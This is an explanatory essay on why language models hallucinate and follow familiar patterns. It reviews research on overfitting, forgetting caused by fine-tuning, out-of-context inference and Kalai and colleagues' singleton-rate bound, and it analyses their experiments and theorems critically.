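Their results don't support their further claim that larger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily trapped. In the Qwen3 family, whose sizes are public, the trap rate was 54.2% with 14 billion weights, 43.5% with 32 billion and 43.3% with 235 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini had high trap rates, but their sizes are not public and they differ from the other models in many ways.

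The researchers built a program around the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model to reduce the errors. It lists the patient's symptoms separately from the first diagnosis, looks up evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases, and counts missing expected signs as evidence against a disease. This lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3% and raised accuracy on controls from 40.3% to 55.5%. Adding a memory of solved training cases lowered the trap rate to 33.8% and raised accuracy on controls to 69.5%. The program still got both cases right in only 24.2% of pairs.

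*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models failed on four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the background knowledge. It attributes these failures to the models' architecture, which it says lacks structured representations that a model can combine, and says greater scale alone is unlikely to fix this. But Claude did better on ScientistQA with more thinking, which suggests that at least some failures to use known facts can be fixed without a new architecture.

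### Sentence structure as a cue

A model can follow a familiar grammatical pattern regardless of what the question means. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studsome whether models link a sentence's grammatical structure, represented as a sequence of parts of speech, to a subject area. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same structure by this measure, and a model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the structure and the name.

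To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 examples linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as country or genre, had its own sentence structure. The wording was deliberately neutral. For countries, for example, it was "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then varied the wording and also tried each pair in sentence structures from other subject areas. These are the results for the largest model, after instruction tuning:

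| Wording | Accuracy in the usual structure | Accuracy in another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The model often failed to recall a fact it had just learned when the sentence was reworded in the form used for another subject area, even though the meaning was much the same. It also gave the trained answer 93% of the time when antonyms were meant to reverse the meaning. This result is weaker than it looks, since one of the "reversed" sentences says that two things "lack a superficial detachment", which still implies that they are connected. Accuracy with random words was low, so sentence structure alone was usually not enough to produce the trained answer. Larger models handled paraphrases in the usual subject area better, but switching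 to another area's form lowered accuracy about as much at 13 billion weights as at 1 billion.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on the instructions they classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. However, they classed an instruction as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model would probably do better on reworded versions of those instructions anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that sentence structure was the cause.

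They describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the tasks. They didn't test any reasoning models. But individual answers do show a model giving a familiar response to a changed question. For example, when asked how one would not label the attitude of a cheerful message about a film, GPT-4o-mini answered "positive".

According to the paper, reliance on sentence structure can lead to hallucination. Its preliminary results appear to be seven sample answers, with no measure of how often this happens. In one, the model linked the United Kingdom to England where the researchers expected London, and in another it linked Ontario to the Ottawa River where they expected Toronto. Both connections are real, so the examples show that sentence structure can change an answer, but not that it makes models assert false connections.

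### Is inflexibility a form of overfitting?

A model can get an altered question wrong without having overfitted. If walking is the right advice for 199 out of 200 short trips, a model that always recommends it has no generalisation gap, for the same reason as the surname rule. It would fail every question on a test made up entirely of exceptions, but only because those questions come from a different source from the training data.

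If the training text contained enough exceptions to learn from, a model that still follows the familiar pattern has underfitted, and stronger weight decay might make the problem worse, as it did with overshadowing.

Overfitting can also make a model inflexible. If every short-trip question in a small fine-tuning set happened to have the answer "walk", a model could learn to give that answer far too readily in ordinary use. The sentence structures in Shaib's experiment are an intermediate case. Compared with ordinary English, the link between structure and subject was an accident of the fine-tuning set, but a new test set built in the same way would contain the same link and so would not reveal any overfitting.

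### Loss of plasticity

A model that gives rigid answers may still be able to learn, so it has not necessarily lost plasticity, which is a network's ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues studied this loss by training networks on long series of tasks. The networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network.

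This can happen, for example, with ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change those weights, and the unit stays inactive. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by regularly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

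Loss of plasticity doesn't imply overfitting either. A network that has lost plasticity fits even its new training examples poorly, which is closer to underfitting. The two problems can share a cause, because the weight growth that makes a network overconfident may also make it harder to retrain, but a network can have either problem without the other.

This difference affects whether further training can fix the error. If a developer added car-wash questions to the fine-tuning data, a model that had kept its plasticity could learn from them, though it might learn only about car washes. Without that plasticity, the model would keep recommending a walk even after many passes through the same examples. TrapQA and MedEinst test models without training them further, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

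## Does teaching a model new facts make it invent others?

Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give false answers about other people and places, including some it used to get right. For example, training a model on the fact that Dimitar Velkov was born in Plovdiv should stop it from guessing his birthplace, but could make it give wrong birthplaces for other people.

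### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a now-outdated model from Google's PaLM 2 family to answer factual questions from memory. Before training, they asked it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups. A fact was "HighlyKnown" if the model always gave the right answer and "Unknown" if it never did. "MaybeKnown" and "WeaklyKnown" covered the facts in between. The researchers then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning set.

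The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its errors on other questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had fitted. In this line of research, "hallucination" usually means this kind of error.

Early stopping avoids most of the damage. The developer tests the model on held-out questions during training and keeps the version that does best, which has already learned to answer in the required form but has fitted few of the unknown facts. Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

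### The same damage in newer models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts.

In the first epoch or two, the smallest model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. The larger models followed the same pattern. When the training data contained only known facts, held-out accuracy stayed high, so extended training alone was not enough to cause the drop.

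They also tried updating only some of the weights. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual memory. These are the final results for the smallest model:

| Weights updated | Training facts | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
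| All | Known and new | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | Known and new | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | Known and new | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | None | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers prevented most of the damage, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts.

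### Names that resemble each other

To find out why the model lost old facts, Kaplan and colleagues taught it the countries of imaginary places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

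This result counts against two other explanations. If the model were running out of capacity, learning a million facts about random identifiers should also have made it forget old facts. If it were learning to answer every question whether or not it knew the answer, it should have picked up that habit equally well from both kinds of place.

The researchers propose a simple model of memory in which each subject has a vector k and each answer has a vector u. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by

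η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The first bracket measures how much the new fact favours answer y, and the second measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises Greece's score for Milan. With enough such facts, Greece can overtake Italy. The interference resembles that in an overloaded Hopfield network, except that here it depends on how similar the names are.

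The researchers tested this by replacing one or two pieces of the name-like places with random ones. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting increased with similarity to real cities:

| New place names | Average similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
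| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is only 1.6 times as high in the last row as in the first, but the drop is almost five times as large. Kaplan and colleagues therefore claim that the theory predicts the order of these results, but not their size.

This looks like overfitting, because error on held-out questions rises while training error falls. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model answered 99% of the known training questions correctly but only 78% of the held-out ones. However, fitting arbitrary data can't be the main cause of the rise in held-out error. The new facts in that experiment came from Wikipedia, so the model was mostly fitting truths. The experiment with random identifiers is even stronger evidence, because the model memorised up to a million arbitrary facts with little harm.

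Weight decay, a standard treatment for overfitting, didn't help much either. Held-out accuracy ended between 78% and 84% at every strength the researchers tried. Self-distillation worked better. It penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy. This cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Forgetting is a better name for the problem, because the model is overwriting facts it already had.

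### When early stopping comes too late

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) independently confirmed the damage, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught the model facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They then fine-tuned it on facts about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000.

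Replacing all the examples for one attribute, such as university, with facts about unfamiliar people cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on ordinary Wikipedia questions also fell, but by less. A few unknown facts did far more damage when the fine-tuning set contained no known facts of the same kind.

Errors spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. In one set of tests, training a model on unknown facts through a reasoning task lowered its accuracy on that task by 25.6%. Accuracy also fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on a task with the same meaning but different wording. This fits the evidence from Shaib and colleagues that models use the form of a sentence as a cue to its subject.

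Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name when answering. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage. But Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that attention patterns hardly changed when they fine-tuned small transformers on new people. They reproduced the forgetting in a network with no attention at all, and attributed it to the feed-forward layers. Kaplan's results support this explanation, because updating the feed-forward layers alone did as much damage as updating everything. Both accounts could be partly right, since attention depends on the output of earlier layers and changes in the feed-forward layers can disturb it.

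The experiments also disagree on when the damage occurs, which affects whether early stopping can help. Kaplan's models lost known facts as they learned new ones, so a developer could stop training in time. In Zucchet's models, accuracy on people from earlier training collapsed in the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people, so stopping early would have left the damage with almost none of the benefit. Zucchet's models had about 44 million weights and had trained only on biographies, so they may be a poor guide to larger ones.

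Even when early stopping works, the model keeps the old facts but doesn't learn most of the new ones. An alternative is to repeat old material. Zucchet and colleagues mixed old biographies into the fine-tuning data, which helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, the model was nearly as accurate on known people as one trained only on known facts.

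### Confident answers about strangers

Teaching a model about some people can also make it too confident about people it has never encountered.

Zucchet and colleagues observed how this develops by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. At regular intervals, they tested the models on new descriptions of the same people, so that a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen. Learning had three phases:

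- The model quickly learned how common each birthplace, university and employer was overall.
- Its loss then stayed level for a long time, at the best value possible for a model that knows nothing about individuals. This plateau was longer when there were more people to learn.
- Finally, it learned which facts belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the model's attention to people's names increased, and it developed the internal connections needed to look up facts by name. As soon as it began to recall facts about people in the training set, it also began to make confident false predictions about people outside it, though it was less confident about them than about people in the training set.

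Suppose there are 100 equally common cities. A model with no information about a stranger should give each city a probability of 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If it gives 90% to one arbitrary city and divides the rest equally, its top guess will still be right 1% of the time, but its average loss will rise to 6.8. For strangers, this is overfitting by the usual definition, because the model's predictions were about as good as they could be during the plateau and more training made them worse. But the same training improved its answers about the people in its training data. Early stopping would prevent both effects, because a model stopped at the plateau would have learned nothing about any individual.

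A model's answers to unfamiliar questions also depend on the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that linking an unfamiliar question to its answer is hard for a model, so it first lowers its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. They call the resulting answer a "blind guess" because it ignores the details of the question. The model then makes the same guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

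They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. On familiar questions, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. On unfamiliar ones, the answer was B half the time and C the other half. Guessing evenly among the four letters gives a loss of 1.39 on the unfamiliar questions, while guessing evenly between B and C gives a loss of 0.69. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. Another model, trained on a set with evenly distributed answers, moved towards an even guess among all four letters.

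The same effect can teach a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues made that the training answer for unfamiliar trivia questions, the model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions instead, the model's rate of giving that answer no longer depended on familiarity. Labeling the unfamiliar questions therefore did more than make the model cautious in general.

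The preference for B and C is overfitting, because the pattern behind it would not hold on an ordinary exam. The researchers planted that pattern, but a small fine-tuning set could contain a similar one by chance. The broader habit of naming a city whenever someone asks for a birthplace is not necessarily overfitting. If every question in the fine-tuning set has a known answer, that habit will also score well on a test set from the same source.

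### From living in Paris to coding in Java

A model can also invent a connection by combining new facts. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the facts that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. If someone then asks which programming language Raul uses, the model may answer "Java". This is called out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that it learned in training and that aren't in the prompt.

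Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process lets a model correctly infer that Raul speaks French. They fine-tuned five models on facts about people with made-up names. In each of five experiments, they paired five facts with five "implications", such as five cities with five languages. The training data contained both the fact and its implication for 20% of the people, but only the fact for the other 80%. The researchers tested whether the model would supply the missing implications.

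One experiment used the real languages of the cities. Another shuffled them, so that Parisians might speak Japanese. The remaining three used arbitrary pairs, such as professions and colours. The score is the average rank of the paired answer among all ten facts and implications, where 0 means that the model considered it the most probable:

| Model | City and language | City and shuffled language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
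|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A random ordering of the ten candidates would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that has learned only that the answer should be a language, and so puts the five languages first in random order, would have an average rank of 2.0. An average rank near 2 is therefore weak evidence that the model has linked a particular city to a particular language.

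Of the 20 scores for shuffled or arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2.0, but several are only slightly below. Mistral's 2.10 for shuffled languages is consistent with a model that had learned only the type of answer. Qwen's 4.55 is no better than chance, though its results varied widely between runs (standard error 2.33). Teaching the models that Parisians speak Japanese may have been harder because pretraining had taught them otherwise.

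The low scores are much more convincing. The paired answer has a rank of at least 1 whenever it isn't first, so an average rank of 0.19 means it was first at least 81% of the time. Gemma therefore completed the shuffled pairs for most of the people tested. The near-perfect scores for real languages are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the models had probably learned before fine-tuning that people in Paris speak French.

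### Why training fills the gap

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a transformer that has a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Its score for answer a, given a person s and a relation r such as "codes in", is

W(a, s) + W(a, r)

where W is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person or relation. (This assumes that the layer always gives the person and the relation equal attention.) In a real transformer, W is the product of two matrices. The value matrix turns each token into a vector, and the output matrix turns that vector into scores. Theorists often merge them into one matrix because every table they can produce together is also possible with a single matrix. But training doesn't find the same table in both cases.

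Here is a simplified version with two people:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

The training data fix three of the entries, but not x. Gradient descent tends towards a solution that fits the data with small weights, as in the theorem by Soudry and colleagues. If the table is a single matrix, small weights mean a small sum of squared entries, which here is 3 + x². This is lowest when x = 0, so the model doesn't connect Raul with Java.

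With separate matrices, it is the weights in the two factors that must be small. The cheapest way to build a table from two factors costs an amount called its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value is the strength of one of the independent patterns that add up to the table. To build a pattern of strength σ, each factor needs a vector of length √σ, and half the sum of their squared lengths is σ. For a table with two rows and two columns, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the size of the determinant:

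3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

This equals 5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum, 4, at x = 1. When x = 1, Raul's column is identical to Alice's, so a single pattern produces the whole table. When x = 0, the model needs a second pattern just to leave Raul unconnected to Java. The model fills the gap with the false connection because this takes less weight than leaving it empty.

The full theorem covers many people and pairs. If the fact and implication both appear for m₁ people per pair, and only the fact appears for m₂, then the missing implication beats every other answer by a margin of at least

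min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

on a scale where every training example has a margin of at least 1. In the experiments with language models, m₁/m₂ was 20/80, so the bound would be 0.5. By the time growing weights have given the training examples margins of 8, the invented answer would have a margin of at least 4. Among ten candidates, that gives it a probability of at least 86%.

In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairs, both versions of the small transformer fitted the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also predicted all the missing implications, while the merged version failed. This is good evidence that how a network represents its weights affects which connections it makes. It doesn't prove that the same process explains the results in Gemma or Llama, which have many layers and had already learned a lot about the world.

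### Reasonable induction

One could object that these models did nothing wrong. In the fine-tuning data, everyone in Paris whose programming language is given uses Java, and people in each of the other cities also share one language. If languages were chosen at random for four people in each of five cities, the probability that everyone in each city would share a language would be about 1 in 30 billion. A person who saw only these data would be right to suspect a rule.

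The researchers did use a rule to assign the answers for the people in the test, so a model that predicted "Java" for Raul was marked correct, although the paper calls this hallucination. If overfitting is defined by performance on new data from the same source, these models generalised well.

Huang and colleagues distinguish good inferences from bad ones by whether the fact and its implication are causally related, but the fine-tuning data doesn't show whether they are. It takes knowledge of the world to tell that people in Paris tend to speak French but can use any programming language. A large language model should have learned this in pretraining, so it is still fair to call it a flaw that a few examples can so easily lead the model to a bad inference.

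The theorem also shows how the same bias can lead to overfitting. Its bound depends on the ratio of m₁ to m₂, not on the number of people. The bound is 0.5 when four people have both facts and 16 have only one fact, and it is still 0.5 when one person has both and four have only one. It stays the same even though a single Parisian who uses Java is almost no evidence of a rule and four who all use it are some evidence. The small transformer learned its connections from just one complete example per pair.

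If a company's fine-tuning data mention one programmer in the Paris office, who uses Java, the model may then predict that the rest of the office uses Java too. If that pattern is only an accident of the sample, the model has learned a false connection, like the rule that the initial Q means Peru. But if nearly everyone in the office does use Java, the connection is more like the surname rule, and learning it is not overfitting.

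## Would hallucination remain if overfitting were eliminated?

A model that learned no accidental rules, such as the one linking the initial Q to Peru, would still face questions about facts that no rule can settle. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained to predict text well will invent some of these facts even if its training text contains no errors. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). If they are right, eliminating overfitting would not eliminate hallucination and would make hallucination worse in one respect.

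### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a corpus consists only of true statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, and each new statement is equally likely to be about any of them. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday. After 1,609 statements, about 200 of these people will not have come up. So about 20% of new statements will be about someone whose birthday was not in the model's training data.

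Two models could read this corpus and a list of all 1,000 names. The first writes only the 800 birthdays it has read, picking among them at random. The second gives each of those birthdays a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is how often each will come up, and divides the remaining 20% evenly among the 365 possible dates for each of the other 200 people.

| Model | Loss on the training statements | Loss on new statements | Share of its output that is false |
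|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeats its training data | 6.68 | Infinite | 0% |
| Leaves 20% for unseen birthdays | 6.91 | 8.09 | 19.9% |

The first model has overfitted. It fits the training statements better than the second, but it assigns zero probability to one new statement in five, which makes its loss on new text infinite. The second model is the best possible predictor given this corpus, but almost a fifth of what it writes is false, because it spreads 20% of its probability over 73,000 combinations of person and date, of which only 200 are true.

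Models in between give a total probability of q to the birthdays they have read. Apart from a constant, their loss on new statements is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), the same expression as for the surname rule, and it is lowest at q = 0.8. When a model reads its corpus only once, its training loss is a loss on new text, so training pushes q towards 0.8. Many passes through the same 1,609 statements would overfit the model by pushing q towards 1, and it would then invent fewer birthdays than a model that had not overfitted.

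The comparison unfairly favors the repeating model, though, because that model selects its own subjects. If a user asks it about one of the 200 strangers, it has nothing to repeat, and any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Overfitting can make such an answer more confident but hardly less accurate, as with the guesses about strangers' cities.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

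Kalai and colleagues reach a general result by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and counts the statement as accepted if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

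err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a statement written by the model is an error
- err_iiv is the share of statements that it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid")
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones
- δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the share of the model's own output that it would accept and the share of real text that it would accept.

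In the birthday example, |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 364,000. Both models accept the 800 birthdays in their training text and reject everything else, the second because it gives each unseen combination a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold. They wrongly reject 200 true birthdays, which make up 20% of real text and 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1 for both.

The two models differ in the bound only by their δ. The second model would accept 80% of its own output and 80% of real text, so its δ is zero and its error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%. The repeating model would accept all of its own output but only 80% of real text, so its δ is 0.2. This brings the bound below zero, so it no longer requires any errors.

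The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, each error that the model accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate on the test, but the model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the misjudged statements are the valid ones that the model rejects. Twice their share of the test equals the share of real text that falls below the threshold, which is within δ of the share of the model's own output that falls there. At most |V| of the statements below the threshold are valid, and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of its total output. The rest of its output below the threshold must be errors.

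The theorem therefore proves only that a model with a small δ must hallucinate if it is bad at distinguishing valid statements from errors, not that every model hallucinates. A small δ is a weak form of calibration and doesn't show that a model is good, since even a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a number close to 1, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. As that number moves away from 1, the loss on real text initially changes at a rate of exactly δ in size. So if δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. But this argument applies to the loss on new text. Training for too long on the same text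 can lower the training loss while δ grows, as the repeating model shows.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a real corpus, but the singleton rate estimates how often they will come up. It is the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus. Each of those facts would have been new to someone who had read everything else, so the rate estimates the chance that the next statement will also be new. The *Nature* paper traces this method to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the birthday example, about 322 of the 1,609 statements concern someone who appears only once. That is 20%, the same as the share of new statements about people the model has never encountered.

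This gives a prediction that one could check against a corpus. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For questions with arbitrary answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term weakens the bound for smaller corpora. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the error rate must be at least 19% if there are a billion examples, but only about 8% if there are a million. With 10,000 examples, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

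They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so a much stronger bound is impossible in this setting. When every fact appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. This is consistent with how rarely models get the capitals of countries wrong.

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem covered only models that write without a prompt and never say "I don't know". One of its correction terms was 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays, this term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. The theorem is better suited to facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as their example of a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once, about half of what a calibrated model writes in this style will be false.

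More data will not necessarily reduce the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that, in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which may turn facts that appeared several times into singletons.

### Repeating facts to reduce invention

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models invent more as the singleton rate rises. They trained simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each item from the one before it. The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. As the rate increased, the share of the models' output records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from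 about zero to about 50%.

This matches the direction the theory predicts, but the relation is not one-to-one. If all the training facts are singletons and only half the output is false, miscalibration must account for the other half. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They advise against using the theorem to predict exact rates, because the relationship varied a lot with the type of model and the data.

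Their second result is more relevant to overfitting. They fine-tuned transformers on biographies and deliberately repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples. This made the models overconfident in the repeated facts, but it cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. We would expect this from the birthday example, where shifting probability towards facts the model has read leaves less for facts it would have to invent.

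The kind of repetition evidently matters, since Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 0.1% of a corpus 100 times badly damaged a model. A more independent test would also help. The journal lists the reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, and these initials and affiliations match those of the two researchers who proved the original theorem.

### Models too simple for the task

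A model can also misjudge statements because it cannot represent the rule that separates true from false. The same theorem covers these errors, which are a form of underfitting. Kalai and colleagues illustrate them with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If that probability is 70% and "his mind" gets the other 30%, the model is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". The average error is 50%, however the probability is split between the two. More training text would not help, but basing each prediction on more of the sentence would.

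For multiple-choice questions with C options, the general form is

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the given design can reach. In the trigram example, C is 2 and opt is one half, so the error rate is at least one half.

Counting letters is a more recent example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly found one D.

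Invented references to books and articles may belong here too. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. But models have often invented references anyway. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why pretraining has to produce such errors, and suggest that limited model capacity may cause them.

Missing facts and overfitting are easily confused, partly because learning theory groups them together. It divides a model's error into approximation error, which comes from a model too simple for the task, and estimation error, which comes from limited data. Kalai and colleagues class errors on unseen birthdays as estimation error, and textbooks discuss overfitting under the same heading. But no method could have worked out those birthdays from the same corpus, so the error on them could not have been lower.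 It would be overfitting only if the model had also become sure of particular dates.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied a related trade-off, which Kalai and colleagues describe as one between consistency (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid output). For many kinds of language, any model that goes beyond its training examples must give up one or the other. Losing breadth is called mode collapse.

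Suppose a model has seen the numbers 4, 8, 16 and 32, and must write more of the same kind. The rule could be "powers of two" or "even numbers". If the model writes only powers of two, it will be right under both rules but will miss most of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". If it writes any even number, it will make errors if the rule is "powers of two". Because the training examples are all valid, the model can't learn from them which numbers are invalid.

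A model that only repeats its training text is the extreme case. Its output is always valid but has no breadth beyond that text. Users want more from a language model, since a search engine can already repeat existing text. The trade-off does not force a model to invent birthdays in particular, because it could decline to answer questions about strangers and still write freely on other subjects.

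### How far the theorem applies to real facts

*Innovation* (2026), a paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework counts anything the source of the training documents could contain as a "fact", whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala say they chose this definition to simplify the notation, and that the results would be the same if truth were defined separately, by the state of the world. The later version avoids the problem by starting from any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors.

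The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. Velkov's birthplace isn't arbitrary in the way his birthday may be, because his surname is evidence of where he was born. The singleton argument doesn't cover the confident errors that such regularities produce. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model may hallucinate less when facts follow a pattern, such as when people always eat the same lunch.

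They also list other limitations. Real facts overlap, since someone who ate at a restaurant last Tuesday has also eaten there at some point. Real documents often contain several facts, which might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. Their kind of calibration is also often impractical to measure in a real model, because it applies to facts, which can be worded in countless ways.

### Saying "I don't know"

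The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained, which imitate their training corpus. People rarely write "I don't know" about a birthday in an obituary, so a model that imitates obituaries will rarely write it either. Adding such statements to the corpus would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would produce them only as often as they appear there.

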